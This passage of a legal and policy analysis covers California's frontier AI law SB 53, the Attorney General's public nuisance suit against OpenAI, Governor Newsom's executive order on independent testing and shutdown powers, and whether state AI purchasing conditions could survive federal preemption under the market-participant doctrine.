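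Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta has accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and putting the public at risk. Governments have long used public nuisance claims, including against polluters and opioid makers, and these claims don't depend on a frontier AI law. Such a law can also support a deception claim, since SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The allegations are only weeks old, and OpenAI may defeat them. But Bonta could serve a subpoena and go to court whether or not any state office used ChatGPT, while a purchasing official who disliked OpenAI's testing could only have stopped buying from it.

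Nobody outside the government can yet tell how well developers are complying with SB 53, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will produce its first anonymised report on incidents in 2027. Ziosi and her co-authors, one of whom now works for that office and another for Anthropic, consider several basic questions still open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules.

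California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18 without waiting for that evidence. The order asked for advice on a wider definition of safety incidents, outside verifiers stationed inside developers' labs, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. He had just signed two laws to support outside checks. One sets up a system for approving independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

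The advice arrived two months later. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a plan in which the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide what to do with them.

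California turned to legislation when its frontier law proved too narrow. The September order mentions the March purchasing order only in its preamble, as a measure to protect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. Supporters of purchasing conditions can fairly say that the state lost time. It could have added a clause on safe testing to its next AI contract within weeks of the breach, while the new recommendations will take effect in 2027 at the earliest. Such a clause would have been worth trying, but the contracts are so small that OpenAI could have declined it.

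### If Congress overrides the states

A federal ban on state AI regulation could preempt a state's frontier AI laws, but it might not stop the state from choosing what to buy, because courts often treat a state that is buying something like any other customer. Lawyers call this the market-participant doctrine, and two Supreme Court cases about labour law mark its limits.

Wisconsin lost the first case, *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986). The state refused for three years to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Wisconsin's defence that this was a purchasing decision. It held that the state was punishing lawbreakers, and that Congress had left such punishment to federal officials.

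A Massachusetts agency won the second case, *Boston Harbor* (1993). The agency was cleaning up the harbour under a court order and required all its contractors to accept a labour agreement that banned strikes during the work. The Court was again unanimous. A private owner might have wanted the same agreement to get the job done on time, so the agency was acting as a customer, and federal labour law did not bar the requirement.

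Suppose Congress overrides SB 53, and a California agency then requires a cyberattack test for the model that will handle its benefit claims. This looks like *Boston Harbor*, because the agency wants a system that works and keeps its records safe. If the state instead refused to buy from any developer that had stopped publishing an SB 53 framework, it would be using its purchases to enforce a law Congress had overridden, and a court would probably compare this to the Wisconsin case. Newsom's idea of avoiding companies that courts have found to violate privacy or civil liberties carries some of the same risk wherever Congress has reserved punishment to the federal government.

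States therefore face much the same problem as the president under the Procurement Act, because the conditions easiest to defend cover only the product. State purchasing conditions can also conflict with federal foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, because Congress had set its own sanctions policy. An administration that called frontier AI a matter of national security would surely cite that case.

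The doctrine is also only a presumption about what Congress meant, so Congress can explicitly allow or forbid state purchasing rules. In his December 2025 order on a national AI policy, President Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws but not lawful state rules on government procurement and use of AI. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, and the exception for procurement and use is only an instruction about what to propose. It doesn't appear in the part of the order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws.

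The bills in Congress are less reassuring for state purchasing rules. The House draft's section on state law is headed "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development". That heading fits SB 53 much better than it fits a purchasing rule, but courts follow a law's operative text, not its heading. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. They had not published its text when Stan reported on it in September, so states could not tell whether it exempted their purchases.

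The timing of a federal law could matter as much as its wording. OpenAI has proposed that Congress copy the main features of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal law and then preempt the states. Khan warns that preemption could displace the state laws immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop the evaluation methods the federal law would need to work.

Purchasing rules might then be the only safety rules a state had left. That is a good reason to write some now and to limit them to the models the state will use, so that they can survive a legal challenge. The rules California has drafted so far would not help much, because they don't address severe risks.

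Federal contracts can also weaken SB 53, even if Congress does nothing. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's federal contract. If a Pentagon contract forbade Anthropic or OpenAI to disclose an incident on a classified network, the company might not have to report it to California. The exception is narrow, and the state had a sensible reason for it, since developers could otherwise be unable to obey both the law and their contracts. But it lets federal officials exempt one company at a time from part of a state safety law, through a contract the public may never see.
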